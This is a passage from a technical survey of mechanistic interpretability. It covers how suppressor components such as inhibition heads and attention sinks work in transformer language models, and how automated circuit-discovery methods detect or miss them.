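Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the name movers. An earlier head can influence a name mover through its values, its keys or its query. The name movers' OV circuits copy whichever names the heads attend to, so the values were unlikely to explain the choice between names. The keys were also unlikely to explain it, because a token's stream depends only on the text up to that point, and the repetition comes after the first "John". That left the query, which the head computes at the last token.

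They then replaced each earlier head's output with its output on the sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the path to the name movers' queries. This corresponds to removing only the path from suppressor to target in the toy gate. Patching heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 lowered the logit difference significantly. Patching all four together moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" back to the first "John". The attention shift matters because a lower logit difference could also have come from the name movers attending to neither name.

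The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small attend from the last token to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. This pattern doesn't show how they suppress, because the heads that *Copying Before Suppression* found in Pythia attend to the same token from the same position, with an average weight of 0.934 in the smallest model, but lower the name's logit directly. Only the path into the name movers' queries shows that the S-inhibition heads act as gates.

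Their signal could mean "avoid the name John" or "avoid the place where John first appeared". To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Using random names in the same order keeps the position signal but makes the token signal irrelevant. Swapping the first two names keeps the token signal but inverts the position signal. Making "Mary" the repeated name inverts both. Combining these changes gives six cases, with these logit differences:

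| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits the table well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t

Here p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or other name. The average error is 7% of the normal logit difference. Position has more than twice the effect of the name. Patching in outputs from sentences with other names in the same order would preserve 69% of the logit difference, so a researcher who did this might conclude that these heads hardly matter.

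The position signal comes from even earlier heads. Some attend from the second "John" to the first, and others are induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Patching these heads with outputs from sentences with altered positions caused at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching them with outputs from sentences where only the names differed caused less than 8% of that drop. The signal seems to encode the distance between the two occurrences of the name, since lengthening the start of the sentence made no difference.

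If the model avoids whichever name is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher logit in 23.4% of cases. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the logit difference was 3.64 and the error rate was 0.4%. This supports the account of the circuit, though not in full detail, because the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary" and the researchers had not studied how these heads behave with two repeated names.

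*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It splits the model's weight matrices into simpler parts and traces a signal that suppresses names from head 8.6 into the attention pattern of name mover 9.6. Gradient-based searches are less reliable here and can drop S-inhibition heads from the circuit, as *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports.

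### Using the same heads to repair another task

If inhibition heads gate the heads that copy, supplying the right inhibition should improve other tasks that require choosing between words in the prompt. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested this in GPT-2 medium. They first found a similar circuit for the name task, with inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13. The circuit also contains a direct suppressor, head 19.1, which attends to the repeated name and lowers its logit. This helps the model choose the right name, whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 small lower the right name's logit.

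The other task asks for the colour of an object. After one solved example, the prompt might mention a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask for the pencil's colour. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours but chose correctly only 49.6% of the time. About 78% of the most important heads were the same as in the name task. The main difference was that three other heads directed the copying heads' attention towards certain tokens, instead of inhibition heads directing it away from others.

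The inhibition heads, which act as the gates, were active on the colour task, but their signal was unhelpful because they attended to all the colours, including the right one. Patching them with activations from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1–3%. Head 19.1, the direct suppressor, was almost off, with most of its attention on the first token and typically less than 5% on the colours.

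Merullo and colleagues then forced these four heads to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours, and let the rest of the model run as usual:

| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Head 19.1 only | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| Inhibition heads and head 19.1 | 93.7% |

The intervention introduced no new mistakes. To check that the inhibition heads worked by gating, the researchers examined the copying heads on the prompts the model had already answered correctly. The copying heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%, and their contribution to the logit difference roughly tripled. Head 12.3 also wrote directly against the colours it attended to, but too weakly to explain the improvement.

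This is good evidence that the copying heads respond to inhibition on more than one task. It doesn't show that the model could have produced the right signal, because the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong. Merullo and colleagues suspect that timing is the problem. The heads that gather information about the question are in layers 11 to 13, so their signal may not be ready when the inhibition heads run in layers 12 and 13.

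### The subspace that carries inhibition

In a later study of GPT-2 small, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for the directions in the residual stream that carry the signal from an inhibition head to its target. They started from a composition score, which measures how strongly one head's output feeds into another's attention:

composition score = ‖W_OV W_QK‖ / (‖W_OV‖ ‖W_QK‖)

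W_OV belongs to the inhibition head, W_QK belongs to the name mover, and ‖·‖ is the size of a matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The score was too noisy to be useful for whole heads, since pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

The composition score became informative once the researchers used the singular value decomposition to split each OV matrix into 64 parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. In head 8.6, one part's composition score with name mover 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average. The other inhibition heads also had a single dominant part. The signal therefore occupies only a few of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and the rest of each head's weights had obscured it.

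The researchers deleted these parts one at a time to confirm that they carry inhibition. They measured the name mover's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the dominant part generally lowered this difference by 7–14%, although it had little effect in head 7.3. They also replaced the output of head 8.10 with a vector along its dominant direction. Scaling the vector one way shifted the name mover's attention away from the first name in the sentence, and scaling it the other way shifted attention away from the second, whatever the names were. This agrees with the strong position signal that Wang and colleagues found.

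Interventions on a subspace can mislead, because a vector can change the output through a route that the model does not normally use. As a check, the researchers swapped only the components along three of these directions between nearly identical sentences. This lowered the average logit difference, which measures the model's preference for the right name, by 97.5%, but changed the preferred name in only 35% of cases.

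On ordinary text, these heads are most active in lists, where they attend to items the model has already mentioned. Merullo and colleagues studied this with prompts that name several objects, repeat all but one in a different order, and leave the model to supply the missing one. They could steer the name mover to different objects by moving through the space spanned by three inhibition directions. With three objects, choosing the region that corresponded to the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86%. The regions became small and fragmented at around nine or ten objects, which suggests that this kind of gate can handle only a limited number of positions.

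The composition score doesn't carry over directly to models with rotary position embeddings. These models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions, so no single QK matrix describes a head. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) includes the rotation in its formula and can still divide an attention score into contributions from pairs of weight components. But it does this for a given input, so it requires analyzing particular prompts instead of searching the weights alone.

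### Attention parked on the first token

When a suppressor turns a head away from every useful token, the head's attention often goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Heads can't attend to later tokens, so the residual stream at that position is the same for every text that begins with the same marker and carries no information about what follows. A head that writes very little when it attends there is effectively off.

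Gurnee and colleagues found that, for the median head in GPT-2 medium, the output from the first token is 19.4 times smaller in norm than the average output from other tokens. A head with all its attention on the first token therefore writes a vector about 5% as long as usual.

They also found neurons that send heads there. For each pair of a neuron and a later head, they computed

score = (W_Q w_out) · k_first

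where w_out is the neuron's output vector scaled to length 1, W_Q turns it into a change in the head's query, and k_first is the key of the first token. A positive score means that the neuron raises the head's attention to the first token, and a negative score means that it lowers it. This is a quick search, because it needs only the weights and one fixed key.

The highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 for head 5.0 was neuron 3594. To test it, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the neuron's contribution from that head's input at one token and left all the neuron's other effects in place. The head then attended less to the first token, and its output grew. They call such a neuron an attention-deactivation neuron.

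Theoretical work explains why trained models rely on the first token. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) proves that, in optimal transformers and under mild geometric conditions, a head can switch off completely only by attending fully to the first token. The head could in principle average other tokens' values to zero, but the model may need those tokens for other purposes. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a single-layer model that must act only when a trigger is present. It proves that, to do this accurately, the model has to put nearly all its attention on a fixed sink token wherever the trigger is missing. With a ReLU in place of the softmax, the model doesn't need a sink.

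*Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) points out that, at a given token, a suppressor can switch off the head that writes a signal or the head that reads it, but can't switch off only the connection between them. Parking a head therefore silences it for every later component, and several outputs will probably change when it becomes active again.

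#### Dormant heads

A head that usually attends almost only to the first token may still have a function. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary* describes a head in Llama 2-7B that does this in Wikipedia text but attends to various tokens in computer code. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds that induction heads also look like pure sinks on ordinary text. When the text repeats, they put 84–93% of their attention on the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

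*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that heads specialised in attending to the first token are often redundant, and investigates whether they can be pruned. Some probably are expendable, but a small change in average loss doesn't show that a head has no role. Pruning an induction head, for example, would do little harm on a test set without repetition.

The sink pattern doesn't always mean that a head is off. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* found two kinds of sink in models that process images. Some have value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting these to zero changed little. Others have value vectors of normal length and give every token a similar update, and setting these to zero substantially changed the later representations. A researcher should therefore measure what a head writes from the sink before calling the head inactive.

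Blocking attention to the sink tests what a parked head could write, but it doesn't reveal whether another component is suppressing the head. In the two-token example, blocking the first token sends all the attention to the name, so the head writes 4 even if the name's score is −3. It would write 4 whether a suppressor had lowered that score or the head had never found a match. To find a suppressor, the researcher has to leave the sink in place and remove the suspected component's effect on the query or key.

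#### Models with a built-in sink

Some newer models have a separate sink that corresponds to no token. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* describes the version in OpenAI's gpt-oss, where each head has a learned number b and the attention on token j is

e^(score of j) / (e^b + sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

The weights on the tokens can then sum to less than one, and the rest of the attention contributes nothing to the head's output. A suppressor in such a model can reduce that output to nearly zero by lowering every token's score, without redirecting attention to any token.

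The learned sink doesn't always replace the first token as the main sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that in one test the learned sink took much of the attention in some heads, while in others the first token remained the main sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes the same problem in DeepSeek-V4 and adds that punctuation can also act as a sink. Estimating how active a head is therefore requires adding up its attention on all of these sinks, since counting only the first token would make some inactive heads look active.

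### Explaining attention scores with features

When a head's attention rests on the first token, a suppressor may have turned it away from other tokens, or there may have been nothing relevant for it to attend to. The attention weights are the same in both cases, but the scores behind them have different causes. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for breaking down these scores, called QK attribution.

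Their method uses sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but learn to reproduce the residual stream itself. These describe the stream at each position as a sum of features, plus a bias and an error. An attention score, before the softmax, multiplies the stream at the query position by the stream at the key position. It is therefore a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (dᵢ · W_QK dⱼ) + bias and error terms

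Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of features at the query and key positions, and dᵢ and dⱼ are the vectors those features write. In the two-token example, the suppressed score of −3 would split into +2 from one pair of features and −5 from another. A head that had found no match might also have a score of −3, but without the +2. As with gated features, the positive input distinguishes the two cases.

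The researcher also has to know which heads to examine. Kamath and colleagues compute how much each head contributes to an edge between two features. The number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, so they place features at every layer to make each edge cross only one attention layer. The drawback is that edges through MLP layers are no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt being studied.

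#### Concordance and discordance heads

In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku checks a statement. Asked for a yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", the model answers "Yes", but it answers "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". The original attribution graphs showed information flowing from "banana" in both cases, but not why it led to different answers.

One group of heads, the concordance heads, carried the information in the yellow case, and another, the discordance heads, carried it in the red case. QK attributions traced this difference to how the color features paired with banana features. Yellow features raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered those of the discordance heads, and red features did the opposite. On the yellow prompt, the discordance heads therefore received a negative contribution that turned them away from "banana".

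To test this, the researchers strengthened a red feature and weakened a yellow one in these heads' queries on the yellow prompt. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind was enough to change the answer. The same heads seemed to check sums. For "18+5=23?", the concordance heads attended more to the second number than they did when the sum was wrong.

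These experiments show that the color features control the heads and that the heads control the answer. They don't fully establish that yellow was gating the discordance heads, because the intervention added red and removed yellow at the same time. The heads may have become active mainly because red gave them something to respond to. Weakening yellow alone would be a better test. If the discordance heads then attended to "banana", that would show yellow had been holding them back.

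Other heads can also hide the effect of such a test. In another example, the model completes a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally", and Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on about 3–10% of the heads to stop it. They suspect that later heads began attending to "Sally" when the earlier ones stopped. Freezing the attention patterns of all the other heads more than halved the number needed. Freezing helps here because the heads under test remain free to respond.

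#### Finding inhibitory effects automatically

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge having no automatic way to pick out the important inhibitory effects. QK attributions include negative terms for every position, but a person has to look through them. Sorting the terms by size isn't enough, because a term's effect on attention depends on the rest of the score. In the two-token example, removing a term of −5 raises the attention on the name from 0.05 to 0.88. If the name's other terms added up to −4 instead of +2, removing the same term would raise the attention on the name only from almost 0 to 0.02.

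The suppression may also appear as a positive term at another position. Adding 5 to the first token's score has the same effect as subtracting 5 from the name's, because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. In that case, a researcher who examined only the name's score would find no negative term. To cover both cases, one could remove each term at each position, recompute the softmax and rank the terms by how much the head's output changes.

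*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) partly automates the search. It describes a head's outputs with rules about pairs of input features. Some of these are absence rules, in which an output feature is active only if a certain distractor is missing, because the distractor draws attention away from the token that would have activated the feature. With such a rule, a researcher knows which token to remove from the prompt and which output to watch.

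Any of these methods can miss a suppressor that its features don't represent. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) therefore calculates how much of each attention score its features explain and how much they leave unexplained. If the unexplained part is large enough to change which token gets the most attention, the listed terms aren't enough to identify what turned the head away. The researcher can still patch whole components into the head's query, as Wang and colleagues did, because that test doesn't require having the right features.

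## What automated circuit searches catch and miss

Wang and colleagues traced the S-inhibition heads by hand, one receiver at a time. Automated searches run the same kind of test over a graph of the whole model. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, with an edge from each node's output to the input of every later node that receives it. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges at this level of detail. The researcher supplies prompts that show a behaviour, a corrupted version of each prompt and a metric. The search returns a circuit, which is a small set of edges that should be enough to produce the behaviour. To test the circuit, the researcher runs the model with every other edge set to its value on the corrupted prompt.

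Automated circuit searches tend to miss direct negative writes because many favor circuits that perform well, and a direct suppressor often lowers performance. Fast search methods also tend to miss gates because they rely on small changes, to which a silenced target barely responds.

### Greedy ablation

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced a greedy search called ACDC. It starts at the output and works backwards. At each edge it swaps in the corrupted activation and measures the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the circuit so far. It removes the edge for good if

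divergence without the edge − divergence with the edge < τ

where τ is a threshold the researcher chooses. On a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had also found.

ACDC can also use a task metric, removing an edge if this lowers the logit difference by less than τ. Removing a negative name mover head raises the logit difference, so the search discards the head however strong it is. In Conmy and colleagues' runs on the name task, ACDC never recovered the negative heads with this metric. KL divergence increases with a change in either direction. ACDC did recover the negative heads when it used KL divergence, but only at very small thresholds.

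Part of the reason may be that ACDC tests each edge with its earlier removals still in place. Suppose six promoters each add 1 to the logit difference and one direct suppressor subtracts 2, for a total of 4. If the search has already removed two promoters, the total is 2. Removing the suppressor brings it back to 4, which lowers the divergence from the full model, so the search drops the suppressor too. The remaining circuit matches the full model's output but omits a component that helped produce it.

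A performance metric penalises any component that works against the right answer, whichever form of suppression it uses. A search based on the logit difference would keep head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium, because it writes directly against the wrong name, but would drop a gate that suppresses a helpful head.

Some searches explicitly filter for heads that support the target task. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) keeps only heads whose ablation hurts the target task more than it hurts matched control conditions. This makes sense for locating retrieval, but it excludes heads that work against the answer, so we can't tell from the resulting list whether the model contains any.

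### Two scores for the same circuit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, separate these two objectives. They start from a circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit difference, and the empty circuit has every edge corrupted. If m(empty) is 0 in the example above, the six promoters without the suppressor have a faithfulness of 6/4 = 1.5, and all seven components together have a faithfulness of 1.

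The first score, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), averages faithfulness over circuits of many sizes. Higher is better, so it rewards the circuit with faithfulness 1.5. The second, the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), averages the distance between faithfulness and 1, so it penalises that circuit by 0.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest CPR for finding what promotes a behaviour. They suggest CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including the parts that work against the behaviour, so a study of suppression needs CMD.

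The results published with *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* show how much the two objectives differ. On the name task in GPT-2 small, a search trained to match the model's output had a CPR of 0.97, while one that ranked edges by averaged gradients had a CPR of 1.85. On average, the second search's circuits produced a larger logit difference in favor of the right name than the full model did. A circuit can do this only by leaving out edges that together lower the logit difference.

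A good CMD doesn't prove that a circuit contains the suppressor, because a circuit with only four of the six promoters also has a faithfulness of 1. Matching all token probabilities by accident is harder than matching one logit difference, but the researcher still has to check which edges the circuit includes.

The benchmark's code ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) found that the absolute ranking can select too many negative edges. In the example, the suppressor has the largest effect of any component, so a one-edge circuit would contain only the suppressor and have a faithfulness of −0.5. Reserving a share of the circuit for positive edges cut the CMD on GPT-2 small's name task from 0.041 to 0.022, but slightly worsened the result for Gemma-2 2B.

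Nikankin and colleagues also recomputed the scores on ten resamples of the data. In GPT-2 small, 9.1% of the edges had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others. A negative score from a single run is therefore weak evidence that an edge suppresses anything.

### Edge attribution patching

ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided this by scoring every edge with attribution patching, the gradient estimate from the worked example. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores, so a strong direct negative write survives even when the metric is the logit difference. EAP can't use KL divergence from the normal run as its metric, because that divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so every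 gradient there is zero.

EAP's scores are only rough estimates of the exact effects of patching, and the two correlated weakly on a task about completing Python documentation (R² = 0.27). One outlier was an edge with a slight negative effect on the right answer, and EAP overestimated the size of this effect. EAP still ranked edges well enough to outperform ACDC overall at recovering circuits that people had found by hand.

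Gates are easier to miss because the gradient is zero or very small when the target is off. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* compared three searches on the name task in GPT-2 small, each of which removed about 94% of the edges. The hybrid first runs EAP with a lenient cut-off, then runs edge pruning on the remaining edges, a slower search that learns which ones to keep. Accuracy here means agreement with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand.

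| Search | Accuracy | Logit difference | Runtime in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.698 | 3.13 | 4 |
| Edge pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 2,921 |
| Hybrid | 0.759 | 3.42 | 1,579 |

EAP alone lost some of the S-inhibition heads, while the hybrid kept all four. Keeping 6% of the edges leaves roughly 1,900, enough to fit the manual circuit's 1,041, so the edge limit does not explain the loss.

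The study covers one task and one small model, and it didn't tune the cut-off for the first stage. The gradient estimate is probably part of the reason the S-inhibition heads scored low, because each head had a significant effect when Wang and colleagues patched the paths from these heads to the name movers one at a time. But the study didn't compare the heads' scores with their exact effects, so the low scores could in principle be accurate, since four heads perform the same function and each might matter little alone.

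Zhang and Wang made that comparison for another head in the same circuit. Exact patching ranked head 4.11 seventh in importance, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. Their warning ratio for this head was 1.32, well above their suggested cut-off of 0.3. The curvature correction moved the head up to 12th. In Pythia-410M, the same cut-off caught 89% of the badly wrong estimates, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had wrong estimates.

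### Averaging gradients over blended prompts

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), averages the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and clean prompts. As in the toy example, averaging can detect a gate that is shut on the clean prompt but open on some of the blends, as well as gates that mask each other.

The gradient of the KL divergence is not zero at the blends either, so EAP-IG can match the model's whole output instead of a task metric. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that this version optimises the quantity researchers usually use to judge the finished circuit. It is therefore the fast method most likely to find both forms of suppression.

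Whether it finds a gate depends on the corrupted prompt. In the toy gate, let t be the strength of the trigger and α the share of the clean prompt in the blend, and suppose both activations change in proportion to α. The target's input is 4t − 6s. If the corrupted prompt keeps the trigger and lacks only the suppressor, the input at each blend is

4 − 6α

and the gate is open until α reaches 2/3. The averaged gradient gives the correct effect, −4. If the corrupted prompt lacks both, the input is

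4α − 6α = −2α

which is never positive. The gate stays shut at every blend, and the suppressor's score is 0. The three-name sentences in the name task are of the favourable kind, because they still contain names to copy but have no repeated name to trigger inhibition.

Another version blends the activations of one layer at a time. If the trigger and suppressor are in different layers, the trigger keeps its clean value of 4 while the suppressor fades, so the gate opens. The compute grows with the number of layers. On the name task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Mueller and colleagues report a CMD of 0.15 for plain EAP, 0.02 for blended inputs and 0.01 for blended activations. In GPT-2 small, all three methods scored 0.03, so the extra gradients don't always help.

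### Learned edge masks

A search can measure the effect of each single edge accurately and still choose the wrong edges if they interact. Mueller and colleagues also tested the searches on a model trained to contain a known circuit, and scored how well each one separated the circuit's edges from the rest. Exact patching of one edge at a time scored 0.28, where 0.5 is chance, while EAP scored 0.73. Exact patching was run on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the failure. It also measures each edge with all the others intact, which can predict poorly what happens when many are removed together.

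Edge pruning gives every edge a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that blends its clean and corrupted activations. Training adjusts all the masks at once to keep the output close to the full model's while using as few edges as possible, and the search then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. The objective favours keeping a direct suppressor whose removal would change the output. Because many edges are partly corrupted during training, a gate that is shut in the normal run may sometimes open, and its effect can then show up in the gradient.

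Automated searches can also miss redundant suppressors because they favor circuits with fewer edges. If two gates silence the same target, either one is enough to reproduce the output, so the search can drop the other. Chen and colleagues found that the starting values of the masks determine which of two such edges survives, while in ACDC the search order does. A researcher who finds one suppressor this way should therefore repeat the search with that edge permanently removed.

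Searching directly for groups of heads can help. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* suppresses a growing set of heads and at each step adds the one that causes the largest further drop in performance. This can reveal a head whose substitute is already in the set. But if neither of two redundant heads has any effect alone, the search has no basis for choosing either, and it stops once the gains become small.

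### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation also works backwards from the output, but it uses rules instead of gradients to divide the output among the inputs of each operation. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, 2025) applies it to patching, with the same number of passes as attribution patching. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on the name task, its results had a correlation of 0.956 with exact patching, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching.

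These results concern whole MLP outputs and don't imply that the method can detect a suppressor that acts by closing a gate. A common rule for activation functions passes back the ratio of output to input. For the toy ReLU at −2, that ratio is 0/(−2) = 0, so the suppressor still receives zero attribution. With GELU, the ratio is about 0.023, and the estimated change from removing the suppressor is +0.14. This estimate has the right sign, unlike the gradient's −0.51, but it is far below the true change of +4.05.

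Automated circuit searches can miss gates on attention entirely. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* points out that some relevance methods treat the attention weights as constants. These methods give a score of zero to any component that acts only by changing a head's query, which is mainly how the S-inhibition heads act.

The paper's own method, GIM, keeps the path through the softmax but recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which spreads the weights more evenly. In the two-token example from the last section, a temperature of 2 raises the suppressed name's share of attention from 5% to 18% and makes the slope steeper. GIM averaged a CPR of 2.13 across the benchmark, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG on blended inputs, but the two methods did about equally well on CMD.

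GIM assumes that all the interacting attention scores change together, which the GIM paper calls naive. When Zhang and Wang used it to estimate the effects of single heads, it was less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. It is therefore better suited to finding candidates than to measuring their effects.

A search over features can miss both forms of suppression. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) hold attention fixed and stop the backward pass at any feature whose signed score falls below a threshold. With a positive threshold, this removes every feature that works against the output, along with anything that acts only through such features. They recover effects on attention by tracing important attention scores separately. They did find suppression in a small circuit they inspected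 by hand, where features for a closing bracket turned off a feature that is active on text inside brackets.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues classify connections by how a receiver combines its inputs. In an AND gate, the receiver is active only if all of its inputs are. In an OR gate, one active input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately.

Noising, which inserts corrupted activations, finds every edge of an AND gate but misses those of an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. Both find ADDER edges. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches and label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. The circuits from the two searches must have about the same number of edges, or some ADDER edges will be mislabeled.

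On the name task in GPT-2 small, AND gates mostly combined heads with different functions, such as S-inhibition and induction heads feeding the same name mover. OR gates mostly combined heads with the same function, such as several S-inhibition heads feeding a backup name mover.

The scheme has no NOT gate, so a suppressor gets one of its three labels. We can work out which one from the toy example, where the direct output is 4t − 4s and the gated output is ReLU(4t − 6s). The trigger and every suppressor are on in the clean prompt, and the suppressors are off in the corrupted prompt.

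| Suppressor | Change from noising | Change from denoising | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct negative write, with or without the trigger in the corrupted prompt | +4 | −4 | ADDER |
| Gate, corrupted prompt keeps the trigger | +4 | −4 | ADDER |
| Gate, corrupted prompt lacks the trigger | +4 | 0 | AND |
| One of two redundant gates, corrupted prompt keeps the trigger | 0 | −4 | OR |

An ADDER label alone doesn't rule out gating. The labels distinguish a single gate from a direct write only if the corrupted prompt also removes the trigger. EAP-IG on blended inputs needs corrupted prompts that keep the trigger, so a researcher may want two sets.

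These changes assume exact patching. With EAP, noising misses even the single gate because it takes the gradient while the target is off. Denoising takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt. If the trigger is present there, the target is on and the estimated change is −6. This overstates the true change of −4, but the search still finds the suppressor.

Combining noising and denoising improved completeness most for EAP. It also made the other searches more consistent. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits of 5,000 edges with different random seeds for the name task. With denoising added, two edge-pruning circuits differed on about 510 fewer edges on average, and two ACDC circuits on 127 fewer. Faithfulness for these two searches stayed about the same as with noising alone, so a faithfulness score wouldn't have revealed the OR edges that noising alone missed.

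### Choosing a search

A reasonable first search for suppression is EAP-IG with KL divergence, absolute scores and a lenient cut-off. The corrupted prompts should keep whatever would activate the suspected target and remove what suppresses it. If there is only enough compute for plain EAP, running it in both directions takes little more and finds some gates that one direction misses. A slower search can then narrow down the result. The hybrid study uses edge pruning for this, while Syed and colleagues recommend ACDC.

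Each result needs its own follow-up test:

- If an edge into the logits has a negative score, recompute the score on resampled prompts to check its sign. Then use direct logit attribution to check that the component writes against the answer on the clean prompt.
- If an edge leads into a query, a key or an MLP, compare frozen and full ablation of the sender to check for gating.
- If only denoising finds an edge, remove it together with other edges into the same receiver.
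- If a suspected suppressor is missing from the circuit, patch it directly, since it may have fallen just below the cut-off.

The final check of a circuit should keep only the edges that the search selected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that many studies keep all outgoing edges of a selected component, which can make a circuit look better than it is. For example, a search might select an S-inhibition head because of its small direct effect on the logits but miss its edge to a name mover's query. Keeping all of the head's outgoing edges would restore that edge, and the circuit would work even though the search never found the gate.

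Averaging can also hide a suppressor. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard methods average each edge's score over the dataset, and so assume that the model handles every prompt the same way. An edge that adds 1 to the logit difference on half the prompts and subtracts 1 on the rest gets an average score of 0. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) instead finds a circuit for each prompt and keeps the components that appear in at least a chosen share of those circuits. This avoids the cancellation, but a high threshold would still exclude a suppressor that acts on only a few prompts.

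A high rank can also be misleading. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) finds that first-layer components rank highly whether or not the model is performing the task, much as a constant bias would. Running the search on control prompts identifies these components.

*CircuitKIT* (2026) makes it easier to compare methods. It combines discovery, evaluation and intervention for models with billions of parameters, and can build matched prompts from a user's own dataset. But neither CPR nor CMD counts suppressors separately, so a good score on either doesn't show that a method can find them. A researcher can test this by running the search on the name task in GPT-2 small, with the same metric and cut-off they use on other models. If the search misses either the negative name movers or the S-inhibition heads, its failure to find suppression in another model is weak evidence that the model has none.

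## Mixed cases and compensation after ablation

Many suppressors in real models fit both definitions, or fit one only on some prompts. The components around them also change their outputs when a researcher ablates part of the model, which can hide the effect of the suppressor, its target or both.

### The label depends on the target

In the toy gate from the worked example, the output is ReLU(4 − 6s), and the suppressor gates the target. If a researcher instead measures the target's input, 4 − 6s, the trigger adds 4, the suppressor subtracts 6, and every test indicates a direct negative write. Both labels are correct, so a claim about suppression has to specify the suppressor, the target and the quantity the suppressor lowers.

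The choice of output quantity also affects what a search can find. In Mueller's example from Pythia 70M, a published circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature for "the next item" with no incoming edges. Mueller reran the search with that feature's activation as the output. In the new graph, features for single numbers fed features for number sequences, which fed features for increasing sequences. Similarly, using a gated feature's activation as the output reveals its suppressors.

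When two suppressors act in a chain, the first one raises the final output. In Gemma3-27B, evidence carriers turn down the gate features, which *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes as the source of the default negative answer, so a carrier favours "Yes". A toy version is

output = 4 − ReLU(4 − 6c)

The output is 4 with the carrier on (c = 1) and 0 with it off. Ablating the carrier therefore looks like ablating a promoter, although the carrier's direct attribution is 0. If the researcher freezes the gate at its normal value, ablating the carrier does not change the output, which shows that the carrier acts through the gate.

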